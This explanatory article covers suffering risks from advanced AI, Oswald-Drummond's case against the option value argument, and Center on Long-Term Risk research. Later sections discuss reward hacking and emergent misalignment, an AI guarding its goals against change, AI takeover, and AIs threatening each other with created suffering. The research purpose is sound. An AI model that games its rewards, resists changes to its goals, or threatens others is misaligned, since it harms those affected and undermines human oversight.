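# Winston Oswald-Drummond on practical ways to reduce s-risks from AI

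## S-risks from AI and what Oswald-Drummond has said in public

An s-risk, or "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. The term comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and careers do the most good. People who use it are mostly thinking of a far future with settlements around other stars, minds that run on computers, and the advanced AI that could bring about either. Winston Oswald-Drummond is one of the few people who have argued in public that some effort should go directly into preventing such suffering.

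An extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. If an engineered virus killed every human being, that would not be an s-risk, because the suffering would be limited to some eight billion people and would end when they died. If humanity instead survived, spread to thousands of star systems and ran its economy on trillions of digital workers who feel pain and cannot leave, an s-risk would have come true, even if the humans were doing very well. One catastrophe can also be both, if an AI kills everyone and then builds suffering digital workers for its own purposes.

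How s-risks rank against extinction depends partly on ethics. People who hold suffering-focused views, which give special priority to reducing suffering, tend to put s-risks first. The transcripts in *Explore every episode of the podcast Pigeon Hour*, a listing of an interview show hosted by Aaron Bergman, include a debate on the underlying question from August 2023. Bergman held that some amounts of suffering are so large that no amount of newly created happiness could justify creating them. He thought a perfectly rational being would refuse to live through the suffering of every factory-farmed animal in return for unlimited happiness. His guest, Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, thought such a being would take the gamble if the happiness were large enough and the odds good enough. But Filan also gives astronomical suffering an astronomical negative weight, so people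 can take s-risks seriously without sharing Bergman's view. The two disagree about whether a great deal of happiness elsewhere could make up for that suffering.

### Three routes from AI to s-risk

Suffering can come about as a by-product. Factory farmers want to produce cheap meat, not to hurt chickens, but the price of the meat doesn't reflect the birds' pain. An AI whose goal had nothing to do with anyone's welfare could treat the minds it created in the same way. It might simulate people or animals in detail to test a plan, or divide its work among subprograms complex enough to feel something, and if pain made the subprograms work better, it would have no reason to leave the pain out. A human society with the same technology could drift into the same practice. This suffering becomes an s-risk when the process causing it can produce the resources for its own expansion, because it can then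 repeat the harm across as much matter and energy as it can reach.

Harm can also be deliberate. Some people enjoy cruelty or want revenge, and in a 2023 conversation with Bergman, Oswald-Drummond raised the possibility that malevolent actors could take control of an AI built to do whatever its operator says. Threats between powerful agents are a less obvious case. Suppose one AI wants a concession from another that cares about the welfare of sentient beings. The easiest way to get it may be to threaten to create enormous suffering. The threatener would rather not follow through, since that uses resources and by itself gains nothing. But the target may refuse on principle, to avoid inviting more threats, and the threatener may have committed itself in advance to make the threat credible. These decisions are each sensible on their own but together produce an outcome that neither side wanted.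 The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with worst-case risks from advanced AI, studies this kind of conflict.

Neglect is another route to s-risks. If some AI systems turn out to be sentient, their owners may not notice, or may have no legal or commercial reason to care. Software is easy to copy, so a mistake about one system could become a mistake about billions of them. Nobody has settled whether a digital system can feel anything, and this route exists only if one can. Bergman discussed the problem in a March 2025 commentary on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill that counts digital minds among the challenges a burst of AI progress would bring. Bergman guessed, admittedly off the cuff, that the odds of people treating AI systems well are roughly even, and thought that if they do, it will most likely be by accident.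 Neglect overlaps with the by-product route, since a suffering subprogram could belong to either, but the remedy differs. Proof that its machines are sentient might lead a society to stop neglecting them, but it would not change how an AI indifferent to suffering behaves.

### The record

Oswald-Drummond's public output on all this is small: one podcast conversation, one essay and some replies to readers.

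| Date | Type | Subject | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 or earlier | Podcast conversation, *Pigeon Hour* no. 4 | Whether work on s-risks can achieve anything | Full name given; clip of about six minutes; error-prone transcript |
| 2023 | Essay on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site | Whether later generations can deal with s-risks | Account name is only "winston" |
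| 2023 or later | Comments by the same account | Replies to readers of the essay | Same account |

The podcast is the item most clearly attributable to Oswald-Drummond, because it gives the full name. Bergman lists the conversation as "Winston Oswald-Drummond on the tractability of reducing s-risk, ethics, and more" in a best-of compilation of *Pigeon Hour* from 24 January 2024. Tractability means how much progress a given amount of extra work on a problem would bring. The conversation is the fourth episode, and it probably dates from no later than 28 July 2023, when episode five came out, if Bergman numbered the episodes in order of release.

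The transcript's wording needs more care than the date. "Tractability" appears at one point as "trapped ability", and "s-risks" appears as "Sris". Errors like these are easy to correct, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact phrasing of any one sentence, particularly any of the many in which Oswald-Drummond hedges.

The essay argues against leaving s-risks to future generations. Oswald-Drummond probably wrote it, though the forum account shows only the first name Winston. The subject fits, since few people named Winston write about s-risks. The opinions fit too. On the podcast, Oswald-Drummond was sceptical of coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer, and then act on that. Replying to a reader of the essay, the account holder argued that an intelligent agent could have more or less any values,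 and doubted that anyone could give AIs values that would please everybody. Both statements express doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine will arrive at the right values. That doubt is common among people who worry about AI, so the match supports the attribution without proving it.

It is unclear whether Oswald-Drummond has ever held a post at CLR or at the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded in 2020. In the podcast clip, Oswald-Drummond refers to the people at both organisations in the third person and mentions no job at either. Copies of the CRS team page from November 2025 and July 2026 do not list Oswald-Drummond, but they are weak evidence about 2023. Without a documented role, there is no basis for treating Oswald-Drummond's remarks as either organisation's policy, or their publications as Oswald-Drummond's views.

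### The exchange on tractability

Bergman was a friendly questioner who agreed with Oswald-Drummond on most things, but they disagreed about whether the work does any good. Bergman had given nothing to CLR or CRS for lack of a theory of change, meaning an account of how research done now would reduce suffering later.

Oswald-Drummond's first answer was about expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by the chance of bringing it about. To use invented numbers, if a project lowers by one in a million the chance of a future in which a trillion beings suffer, its expected effect equals sparing a million beings for certain. Oswald-Drummond added that the problem is very neglected, so at least some people should work on it even if success is unlikely, then said this might undersell the case.

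Bergman did not dispute the multiplication, but it needs a starting probability, and the clip doesn't include one. It also magnifies mistakes, because a project that raised the chance by one in a million would do as much expected harm as one that lowered it by the same amount would do good. So the steps in between matter, and Oswald-Drummond was more concrete about those. Oswald-Drummond thought people at CRS and CLR were already talking to staff at AI labs and to some people in politics, and research gives them specific recommendations to bring to those meetings. Apart from its findings, research also shows outsiders that the people behind it are capable and thoughtful, and it helps build a community, whose benefits may come mainly in later years.

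A particular research agenda for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would have won Bergman over. Suffering-focused researchers would pick an agenda they thought especially promising, push it into mainstream alignment work, and hope that it spread from there to the AI industry. Oswald-Drummond did not claim to have such an agenda and disclaimed expertise on the point, suggesting more modestly that labs already building powerful AI could add safeguards so that a system that fails does not cause vast suffering.

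By the end, Bergman conceded that more research and outreach might be going on than the organisations' websites had suggested. This is weak support, because Bergman had admitted to doing no research for the episode, and Oswald-Drummond did not name any lab, meeting or adopted recommendation. The clip shows that Oswald-Drummond had a theory of change in 2023, but it contains no evidence that the theory was working.

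### Reading a record from 2023

Most of this record predates the AI systems of 2026 by about three years, and the politics around AI were already changing when Oswald-Drummond spoke. The same best-of compilation includes a clip of Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, preparing a protest for 21 October 2023, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety. Elmore said that at the start of that year nobody had expected AI risk to become a mainstream topic.

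Some of Oswald-Drummond's claims were about the situation at the time he spoke. He said that s-risks were very neglected, that people from CRS and CLR were in touch with the labs, and that certain safeguards looked more tractable than a complete solution to alignment. Each claim needs checking against later evidence before anyone repeats it in the present tense.

The conditional claims are less dated. If an AI reliably obeys whoever operates it, a cruel operator can use it cruelly, and that is as true of the systems built since 2023 as it was of the ones people imagined then. The point that intelligence does not guarantee good values also still holds. Three years of newer systems could change how likely the condition is to be met and how much time remains to act, but the 2023 record contains no figure for either.

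## The argument against leaving s-risks to future generations

According to the option value argument, even people who doubt that humanity's future will be good can have a reason to prevent extinction. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, later generations can use knowledge that nobody has now to study whether its future will be good, and can choose to end humanity if that turns out to be best. Oswald-Drummond, who probably wrote *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* (2023), thinks the argument fails in the futures where people would most want it to work.

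### The missing premise

Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis, attributes the argument to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Will MacAskill. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that humanity would always have the option of letting itself go extinct later or, more realistically, of greatly reducing its population. Written out as premises, the reasoning is roughly this:

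1. Nobody knows today whether humanity's future will be good or bad on balance.
2. Extinction is permanent, but a decision to continue is not.
3. Later generations will know more about ethics and about the world.
4. If the future is going badly, they will be able and willing to stop it.
5. So humanity should survive for now and leave the decision to them.

Oswald-Drummond attacks the fourth premise, which people tend to skip when they state the argument quickly. Stopping a terrible future would require control over events and enough concern for others to use that control. A civilisation with both would probably have changed course long before it produced an s-risk. If the inhabitants of a dystopia could reflect and coordinate, Oswald-Drummond asks, "why would these worlds be so dystopian?" They might have lost control to an AI, be spread over settlements too far apart to agree on anything,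 or be in control but not care.

Rozendal reaches the same conclusion by asking what makes an option valuable. An option is valuable only if there is real uncertainty about whether you will need it, losing it is irreversible, and you can choose well once you know more. Human civilisation meets the first two conditions. It meets the third only in futures where people are able and motivated to change direction, and most of those futures look good anyway.

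Survival does give people a chance to correct a future that goes wrong through neglect, since a decent society could stop mistreating its digital workers once it learned they were suffering. Oswald-Drummond's claim is about the most severe s-risks, and it is most convincing when the cause is an indifferent AI or a cruel ruler.

Oswald-Drummond concludes that some resources should go to preventing worst-case outcomes in advance, but says explicitly that this is no reason to consider raising extinction risk. The aim is to improve the future, assuming humanity survives.

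### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Extinction counts as zero, and survival leads to one of three futures.

| Future after survival | Chance | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | +100 | +70 |
| Bad, and its people can stop it | 10% | −20 | −2 |
| Bad, and nobody can stop it | 20% | −50 | −10 |

Survival has an expected value of 58 units, after a loss of 12 from the two bad futures. If people stop the bad future that can be stopped, its value rises from −20 to zero, which recovers 2 of the 12 units. Work done in advance that halved the severity of the unstoppable future would recover 5.

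That ranking depends on the worse future being both impossible to stop and fairly likely. If the stoppable future had a 20% chance and the unstoppable one 10%, the option would recover 4 units, while halving the severity of the unstoppable future would recover only 2.5. Oswald-Drummond gives a good reason to expect worse futures to be harder to stop, but he doesn't estimate how likely either future is. The example also leaves out how much money and effort it would take to halve the severity of an unstoppable future, or whether that is possible at all, and the option value argument doesn't help answer either question.

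### What the essay takes from earlier writers

Oswald-Drummond's own argument fills only a few paragraphs. The rest of the essay quotes earlier work, including a beginner's guide by Anthony DiGiovanni, who adds that averting s-risks may be more tractable than ensuring that AIs never want to disempower humans.

The claim about who controls bad futures comes from Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They define option value narrowly, as the value of letting later agents decide against settling space, where most future beings would live. To make that choice well, those agents would need better values or better knowledge than people have today. They would also have to resist strong economic incentives and coordinate so that no group went ahead alone. Agents that good would probably settle space decently anyway. Most of the expected harm comes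 from indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, who would choose worse than people would now.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also use made-up numbers. They imagine being evenly split on whether they would, on reflection, hold a downside-focused view (that preventing very bad outcomes matters more than creating very good ones), and on whether good or indifferent actors will control the future.

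| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| Downside-focused view | −100 | −10, or 0 with the option to stop |
| Balanced view | −5 | +100 |

The option changes only one cell, so the −100 remains. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected value of settling space rises from −3.75 to −1.25. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also ran a model in which the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and found an option value of 0.07. They add that option value is larger for people whose doubts are mainly about ethics. Someone who trusts future generations but isn't sure which moral view is right has good reason to defer to them, but deferring gains nothing for someone who fears that future agents won't be altruistic at all.

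They conclude overall that reducing extinction risk is good on most moral views that judge acts by their consequences. One of their reasons is that this work often makes the world more peaceful and better coordinated. Oswald-Drummond borrows their rejection of a different argument for the same conclusion.

Lukas Gloor argues in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* that leaving moral philosophy to later generations ensures that people will act on a downside-focused view only if careful altruists end up in charge. In that case, most bad futures have already been averted. Gloor worries that events could pass a point of no return while compassionate people have no control over them, so people may finish reflecting too late to act on their conclusions.

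In a passage Oswald-Drummond quotes at length, Gloor also concedes that option value still raises the priority of extinction risk "quite a bit", though not overwhelmingly. Some risk of terrible outcomes will remain even after long reflection, so it would help to have thoughtful people around to reduce it. Our descendants may also discover something that changes how these risks look, including that failing to act was the greater danger. Gloor doesn't think this makes extinction the top priority for someone who gives only a small credence, say 1 to 20%, to views on which creating good futures matters most, but thinks it becomes highly relevant at higher credences. Oswald-Drummond is less favorable, saying only that the argument isn't very strong.

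The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks, because their views are closer to one shared line of thought than to several independent judgements. Oswald-Drummond thanks Gloor for comments on the essay. Rozendal learned the arguments from people at the Effective Altruism Foundation and cites Brauner and Grosse-Holz.

### Why this is no case for extinction

In the worked example, survival is worth 58 units even if nobody uses the option to stop, so extinction is unattractive even without the option value argument. This holds only for people who count the good future at its full +100. Someone who gave it no weight would value survival at −12, or −10 with the option, and would need another reason not to welcome extinction.

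Human extinction may not prevent the suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that extraterrestrials, an uncontrolled AI or another species might settle space instead and treat other beings worse than humans would. People who are pessimistic about human expansion therefore have more reason to worry about extinction than they first thought.

Another consideration is ordinary morality. In March 2025 John Salter wrote in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), on the EA Forum, that the far future looked bad on average. Greg Colbourn asked why he didn't then work to increase extinction risk. Salter answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing people. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, noted that trying to persuade others that preventing extinction does harm wouldn't break those rules. Oswald-Drummond's essay doesn't come close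 to arguing that preventing extinction does harm.

### Objections from readers

One reader of the essay went further than Oswald-Drummond, arguing that even a future in which humans stay in control and reflect carefully could be terrible, because many people hold horrifying values. They might accept enormous s-risks for the sake of enormous happiness, endorse harsh retribution, punish outsiders and heretics, or care more about free will than about preventing harm. The reader compared humanity to an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and pauses for a long reflection on whether to make them green or blue.

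The first item on that list is not unusual. Daniel Filan defended a similar trade in the *Pigeon Hour* debate. It is much harder to say how common the vengeful values are. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, came across survey results in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal unbearable pain, with similar results in three other countries. Dai suspected an error or careless answers.

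If the reader is right, the case for acting early is stronger, but keeping humans in control of AI would no longer be enough. Somebody would also have to influence what those humans want. The reader's view would also weaken the assumption, in Brauner and Grosse-Holz and in Gloor, that futures run by reflective people mostly go well on their own.

Another reader objected to the essay's original use of "existential risk", which covered both extinction and undesirable lock-ins that fall short of an s-risk. A lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. The reader argued that if the future is bad on balance, preventing extinction is bad too, whereas preventing undesirable lock-ins seems good however the future turns out. Oswald-Drummond mostly agreed and edited the essay to cover only extinction, but noted that a bad lock-in might still prevent something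 worse.

The edit made the essay clearer, but it also removed the reply to a better version of the option value argument. Oswald-Drummond had included lock-ins to answer people who say that future generations can coordinate to prevent s-risks as long as we avoid lock-ins in the near term. Bostrom's original argument is closer to this version than to the one about extinction. He wanted to preserve, and ideally improve, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer the future accordingly, which takes much more than survival. A world that kept that ability would be much better placed to stop an s-risk, and the essay now doesn't answer someone who proposes aiming for such a world.

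Dai also complained that the title could lead people to remember the essay as showing that preserving options never works, when it concerns only one way of preserving them, and suggested naming extinction in the title. The title has not changed, but Dai is right. If the worst futures are those in which people have lost the power to change course, then protecting that power is one of the more obvious ways to address them. Dai would prefer to pause AI development now, partly to gain time to work out how to improve the long-term future. That is also an option value argument, and nothing in Oswald-Drummond's essay counts against it.

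### The 2025 debate on extinction and the quality of the future

From 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the EA Forum debated whether an extra person or dollar does more good by making extinction less likely or by improving futures in which "we" survive. The organisers included Oswald-Drummond's essay in the reading list in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* and classed it as favouring better futures.

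The word "we" soon caused problems in the debate, because the organisers had defined it as intelligent life originating on Earth. If an AI killed every human and carried on, that would not count as extinction, at least on a literal reading. Owen Cotton-Barratt concluded that nearly all work on catastrophic risk from AI counts as improving futures in which "we" survive. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) includes estimates that varied accordingly. One participant put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill guessed 1 to 5% for passing a point of no return, and Colbourn, who doubts that AI successors would matter morally, said about 90% on the default path.

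This matters for Oswald-Drummond's argument because the contrast between preventing extinction and preventing s-risks is clearest for pandemics and asteroids. Gloor's claim that preventing extinction preserves little option value covered only risks other than AI. With AI, the same research might both keep humans alive and prevent a machine indifferent to suffering from gaining power.

Several people who thought the quality of the future mattered more still voted for preventing extinction, because they doubted that anyone could do much to improve it. A user named Buck called improving good futures probably more important but much less tractable. Toby Tremlett, who hosted the discussion, also worried that our visions of the future may age badly, since those that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, whereas most moral views recommend avoiding extinction. His worry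 is a serious objection to designing an ideal society, but a weaker one to preventing astronomical suffering, which a wide range of moral views would also condemn.

MacAskill's answer on tractability was partly historical. A decade earlier, work on AI takeover had seemed hopeless to him too, with almost nowhere to work or donate, and research and new organisations had since made it tractable. He gave engineered pandemics as another example. But two fields that became tractable are weak evidence of how often neglected fields do.

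Extinction is permanent, but changes to values and institutions could easily fade over the centuries. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen therefore asked whether the case for improving the future depends on a near-term event locking such changes in. MacAskill thought a lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, since AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and settled star systems might be easy to defend. Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction was at least as likely.

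Oswald-Drummond's case against the option value argument depends on lock-in being reasonably likely, but Oswald-Drummond doesn't argue that it is. A future nobody can stop is one in which something has locked in. If bad institutions usually faded, later generations could correct them, and the option value argument would recover much of its strength. The argument stays weak if such institutions tend to last, and early work could then have a lasting influence on them.

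MacAskill has since developed the case at length. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argued that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because a future that avoids it could still fall far short of what is possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, contains a formula for comparing the two kinds of work. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. The subscript b marks the baseline, in which someone wastes their time or money, and x marks the action under consideration. The gain from the action is then

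(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if catastrophe doesn't happen. In one of the paper's examples, a world government cuts the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but makes every later period 5% worse. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone who always minimised existential risk would choose the government.

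The worked example fits the formula if "catastrophe" means extinction alone. Suppose survival has a 90% chance and is worth 60 units, counting the option to stop. Halving the severity of the unstoppable future raises the value of survival to 65 units, an expected gain of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 units. The same gain from preventing extinction would require raising the chance of survival by 7.5 percentage points, to 97.5%.

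But *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the wider meaning, in which any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential is a catastrophe. An unstoppable s-risk therefore counts as one. Preventing it would change the first term, but making it less severe would change neither, because the formula doesn't distinguish between catastrophes. Those differences matter a great deal to Oswald-Drummond, since a galaxy full of suffering workers is an s-risk and a dead planet is not, though both are catastrophes.

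People who want to improve the future may therefore still neglect s-risks. Tyler John, a researcher and grantmaker, said at Tremlett's symposium that he tends to give them low priority because he expects suffering to be a very small part of what our descendants do with their energy. He was less sure about the extremes, where the best futures seemed to him only moderately appealing and the worst truly awful.

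## Technical work: safer failures and less conflict between AI systems

Oswald-Drummond's fullest remarks on AI are replies to a reader of the essay who seems to have expected intelligent systems to end up with nuanced values. Oswald-Drummond granted that intelligence and good values might go together in practice but denied that they have to, citing the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky defines this in *Orthogonality Thesis* as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can pursue any kind of goal. If an alien credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty figuring out how to make a lot of them. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way.

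A forum post titled *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* objects that being able to imagine such a machine doesn't settle the question. It argues that an agent vastly smarter than John von Neumann might work out that some things aren't worth doing, and that its makers can't simply program in a desire strong enough to survive that discovery. One answer, from Oswald-Drummond's replies, is that even if there are moral truths and an AI is clever enough to find them, it doesn't have to care about them. It could know that its values are crude by human standards and still act on them. Philosophers have long disputed whether recognising a goal as worthless gives an agent any motive to drop it, but the case for precautions requires only a serious chance that a powerful AI will be indifferent to suffering.

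Oswald-Drummond added that AIs with nuanced, humanlike values could still produce a lock-in, though one the reader didn't mind. People would still disagree about values even with perfect information, so someone would always be unhappy with the result. But Oswald-Drummond wasn't sure AI would cause a lock-in at all, because powerful AIs may be so widely distributed that no single system takes over.

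That last remark implies, though Oswald-Drummond did not say so, that research on bargaining matters more the more likely a world of many AIs is. A single AI in full control has nobody to bargain with, whereas ten powerful AIs make 45 pairs, and a threat or a failed negotiation between any two could end badly. But such a world might not last. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, worries about the first AI that can both win a competition with the others and lock in its goals. An AI with goals of its own has a strong reason to protect them, because it judges any change to them by the goals it already has.

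### Making failure less harmful

Worst-case AI safety is work to ensure that if AI systems fail, they don't cause vast suffering. Tobias Baumann described the idea in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018). If the main approach to AI safety doesn't work, fail-safe measures should at least make the failure "benign" in this sense. Oswald-Drummond later proposed something similar on the podcast but offered no design.

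One failure to guard against is a near miss, in which training almost succeeds in aligning an AI. DiGiovanni points out that most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so most alignment failures would not produce an AI that aims to increase it. A near miss is more dangerous in this respect because it makes suffering an important factor in the AI's decisions but gets something wrong. OpenAI had a harmless near miss in 2019, when a bug trained a language model to maximise outputs that people rated poorly instead of avoiding them.

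A simple invented example shows how a safeguard could work. Suppose an AI scores possible futures by h − s, where h is the amount of happiness and s the amount of suffering. A sign error turns the score into s − h, and the AI tries to create suffering. Suppose instead that the designers had used h − s − 10d, where d counts copies of some useless object that takes as many resources to make as one unit of suffering. Nobody has a reason to make the object, so the extra term changes nothing while the system works. After the same sign error, the score is s − h + 10d. Each object now adds ten times as much to the score as a unit of suffering, so the AI fills its territory with the objects. It might still kill everyone, which would be a catastrophe but not an s-risk.

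The extra term helps only if the error flips the whole formula. If it flips only the sign on suffering, the score becomes h + s − 10d, and the AI will create suffering and avoid the junk. The term also doesn't protect against an AI with a mistaken idea of happiness, which might fill the universe with miserable minds that it believes are happy.

An AI that doesn't care about suffering needs a different safeguard, such as a ban on running subprograms complex enough to feel pain. AI safety researchers call the problem with such bans the nearest unblocked strategy. An AI that cannot reach its goal in one way looks for the closest way that the ban doesn't cover, which might be to run a subprogram that falls just outside the designers' definition of a mind. Baumann concedes that this problem limits what fail-safe measures can do for alignment in general.

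Ordinary alignment work would prevent many of these failures, and the essay quotes Gloor in favour of it. But DiGiovanni doubts that more of it reliably reduces s-risks. An AI that shares most people's values might spread sentient life widely without doing much about the suffering in it. Better alignment would also give a malevolent operator better control, a danger Oswald-Drummond raised with Bergman. And making a system's values closer to human ones also brings it closer to a near miss. DiGiovanni still expects solving alignment to put decision-makers in a better position to deliberate about settling space, so these concerns are reasons to add safeguards, not to oppose alignment research.

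### A threat and a decoy

Even AIs that do exactly what their makers intended could cause an s-risk by threatening one another. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can bargain and cooperate without destructive conflict. DiGiovanni's guide recommends this research, but Oswald-Drummond's essay quotes a different part of the guide. Neither the essay nor the replies to readers discuss bargaining between AIs or the surrogate goals described below.

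In a hypothetical conflict, a guardian AI protects sentient beings and a raider AI seeks resources. The raider demands 20 units from the guardian and threatens, if refused, to create suffering that the guardian counts as a loss of 60 units. The raider would lose 5 units by carrying out the threat. If p is the chance that the guardian gives in, the raider's expected gain from making the threat is 20p − 5(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 0.2. If p is 0.5, the raider expects to gain 7.5 units and the guardian expects to lose 40.

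A surrogate goal is a decoy for threats. Before anyone makes a threat, the guardian's designers make it care about something harmless, such as the number of copies of a meaningless file. The guardian now also treats a large enough pile of these files as a loss of 60, and the raider can produce the pile using 4 units instead of 5.

| Outcome | Raider | Guardian, by its original values |
|---|---|---|
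| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Guardian gives in | +20 | −20 |
| Guardian refuses, raider creates suffering | −5 | −60 |
| Guardian refuses, raider copies files | −4 | 0 |

If the guardian is as likely to give in as before, the raider expects to gain 8 units from threatening to copy files and 7.5 from threatening real suffering, so it threatens to copy files. The guardian still loses 20 units half the time. The other half of the time, the raider fills some disks with meaningless files, which does no harm by the guardian's original values. By those values, the guardian's expected loss falls from 40 units to 10.

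Both sides do better, so this is an example of a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni uses the term for procedures in which people delegate strategic decisions, for instance to AI systems, and reach an outcome every party prefers to the default. The scheme doesn't depend on the raider's goodwill, because the raider gives up nothing.

This depends on the guardian taking threats against the decoy almost as seriously as threats against real beings. In this example, if the chance of giving in to a decoy threat falls from 50% to 47%, the raider expects only 7.28 units from threatening the files and goes back to threatening suffering. The raider also has to believe that the guardian cares about the files, which is hard to prove to an opponent who knows why the guardian might pretend to. Making decoy threats easier to carry out also has a drawback. Threats are now worth making whenever p is above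 one in six, so some agents who would have left the guardian alone will threaten it.

A guardian that truly cares about the files may want to protect them with a second decoy, and then a third. A surrogate goal is also no use against a raider that enjoys cruelty, because the raider wants the suffering itself rather than a concession.

Surrogate goals are also a poor substitute for alignment, because designers who can't control an AI's goals can't reliably give it a surrogate one. Baumann therefore counts surrogate goals in an aligned AI as worst-case AI safety but not as a fail-safe measure. Fail-safe measures are meant for cases where alignment fails, whereas surrogate goals in an aligned AI protect against other agents.

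Bargaining can fail even without threats if AIs have incompatible standards of fairness. For example, two AIs might have to divide 100 units. One is convinced that an equal split is fair, while the other thinks it deserves 70 because it contributed more. If each has committed to refusing less than what it considers its fair share, they won't agree, because their demands add up to 120. DiGiovanni notes that AIs from different labs could have incompatible standards simply because the labs trained them independently.

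### CLR's agenda since 2023

CLR shared DiGiovanni's guide on the EA Forum in October 2023. Its technical agenda is mostly game theory. Besides bargaining and surrogate goals, it covers agents that can read one another's programs, so each can agree to cooperate if the other's code does the same. It also covers disclosure. Two agents may risk a fight because neither knows how strong the other is, and a trustworthy way to reveal this could remove the reason to fight.

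CLR has since narrowed its theoretical work and started experimenting on language models. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its empirical researchers study how models acquire undesirable personas, which are stable characters that shape behaviour across many situations. CLR staff contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment, in which further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious much more generally. They later worked on a paper showing that training on examples of reward hacking, where a model games its score without doing the task, can have the same effect. CLR regards a malicious persona as an especially worrying alignment failure because such a system might want to do harm.

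CLR also led work on a remedy, inoculation prompting. During training, developers explicitly tell the model to show the bad behaviour, so that it learns to misbehave when told to and is less likely to adopt misbehaviour as part of its character. Anthropic found that this prevented reward hacking and the broader misalignment that comes from it. In research not yet published, CLR was testing whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful. A spiteful AI would accept losses to hurt a rival, which would make the raider in the example above much more dangerous.

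The theoretical work now centres on safe Pareto improvements. In 2025, CLR began drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make advanced AIs more likely to use these improvements, and it planned to turn the policies into practical requests in 2026. Companies may not need to do anything, since capable AIs might, without prompting, adopt arrangements that benefit everyone. CLR has therefore studied when they wouldn't, and when promoting such arrangements might undermine them. A third line of research, "strategic readiness", is about when it is safe to act on either agenda.

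Emergent misalignment comes close to the kind of agenda that Bergman asked for when arguing with Oswald-Drummond in 2023, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published follow-up work. That follow-up work is better evidence that research can reach the labs than anything Oswald-Drummond offered on the podcast. But the topic interests anyone who wants well-behaved models, so its popularity doesn't show that labs will adopt measures whose only benefit is to prevent s-risks. The policies on safe Pareto improvements will be a harder test of whether they will.

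CLR is also small and has had a difficult time. Its executive director left that post in January 2025, and its new research director left in August. After more staff left, CLR cut back on community building, which Oswald-Drummond had counted among the main benefits of this research. It sought $400,000 for 2026, partly to hire one to three empirical researchers and someone to run the community work.

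### Whether s-risks are easier to prevent than AI takeover

The essay quotes DiGiovanni's claim that if averting s-risks is easier than building AIs that never seek power over people, then keeping options open for later generations isn't necessarily a reason to work on extinction risks from AI. Oswald-Drummond doesn't argue in the essay that averting s-risks is easier, but made a similar point on the podcast, saying that limited safeguards seemed more tractable than solving alignment completely.

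DiGiovanni's main reason is that preventing s-risks is a smaller task than preventing misalignment. Bringing the chance of misalignment close to zero may require fundamental changes in how developers build AI, such as far better methods for interpreting large neural networks. Preventing s-risks may require only rough control over a few things, such as whether an AI is spiteful or how it responds to threats. Some s-risks would come from malevolent people, whose behaviour is probably easier to predict than an advanced AI's. S-risks are also neglected, so the best opportunities to reduce them may still be open.

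All of this is plausible, but calling s-risks "more tractable" can obscure how much less likely they are to begin with. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20% and the chance of an s-risk from AI is 1%. Halving the s-risk removes half a percentage point, while reducing the risk of takeover by a twentieth removes a full point. The work on s-risks then does more good only if an s-risk is more than twice as bad as a takeover. Many people would accept that, and some would put the ratio far higher, but their argument would depend on severity as well as tractability. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction and calls the overall comparison unclear. The smaller problems must also be hard enough that other people wouldn't solve them anyway.

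A more basic objection is that nobody can measure success. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival (2025) admits that people who do this work well may have no visible results, and recommends using observable proxies that probably correlate with lower risk. This is an immediate problem for donors. On its *Center on Long-Term Risk Fund* page for prospective donors, Giving What We Can offers no information on cost-effectiveness beyond saying that the fund works in a high-impact area and takes a reasonably promising approach. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026, names several institutional funders, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their support shows that some professional grantmakers find the work promising, but they cannot count averted s-risks either.

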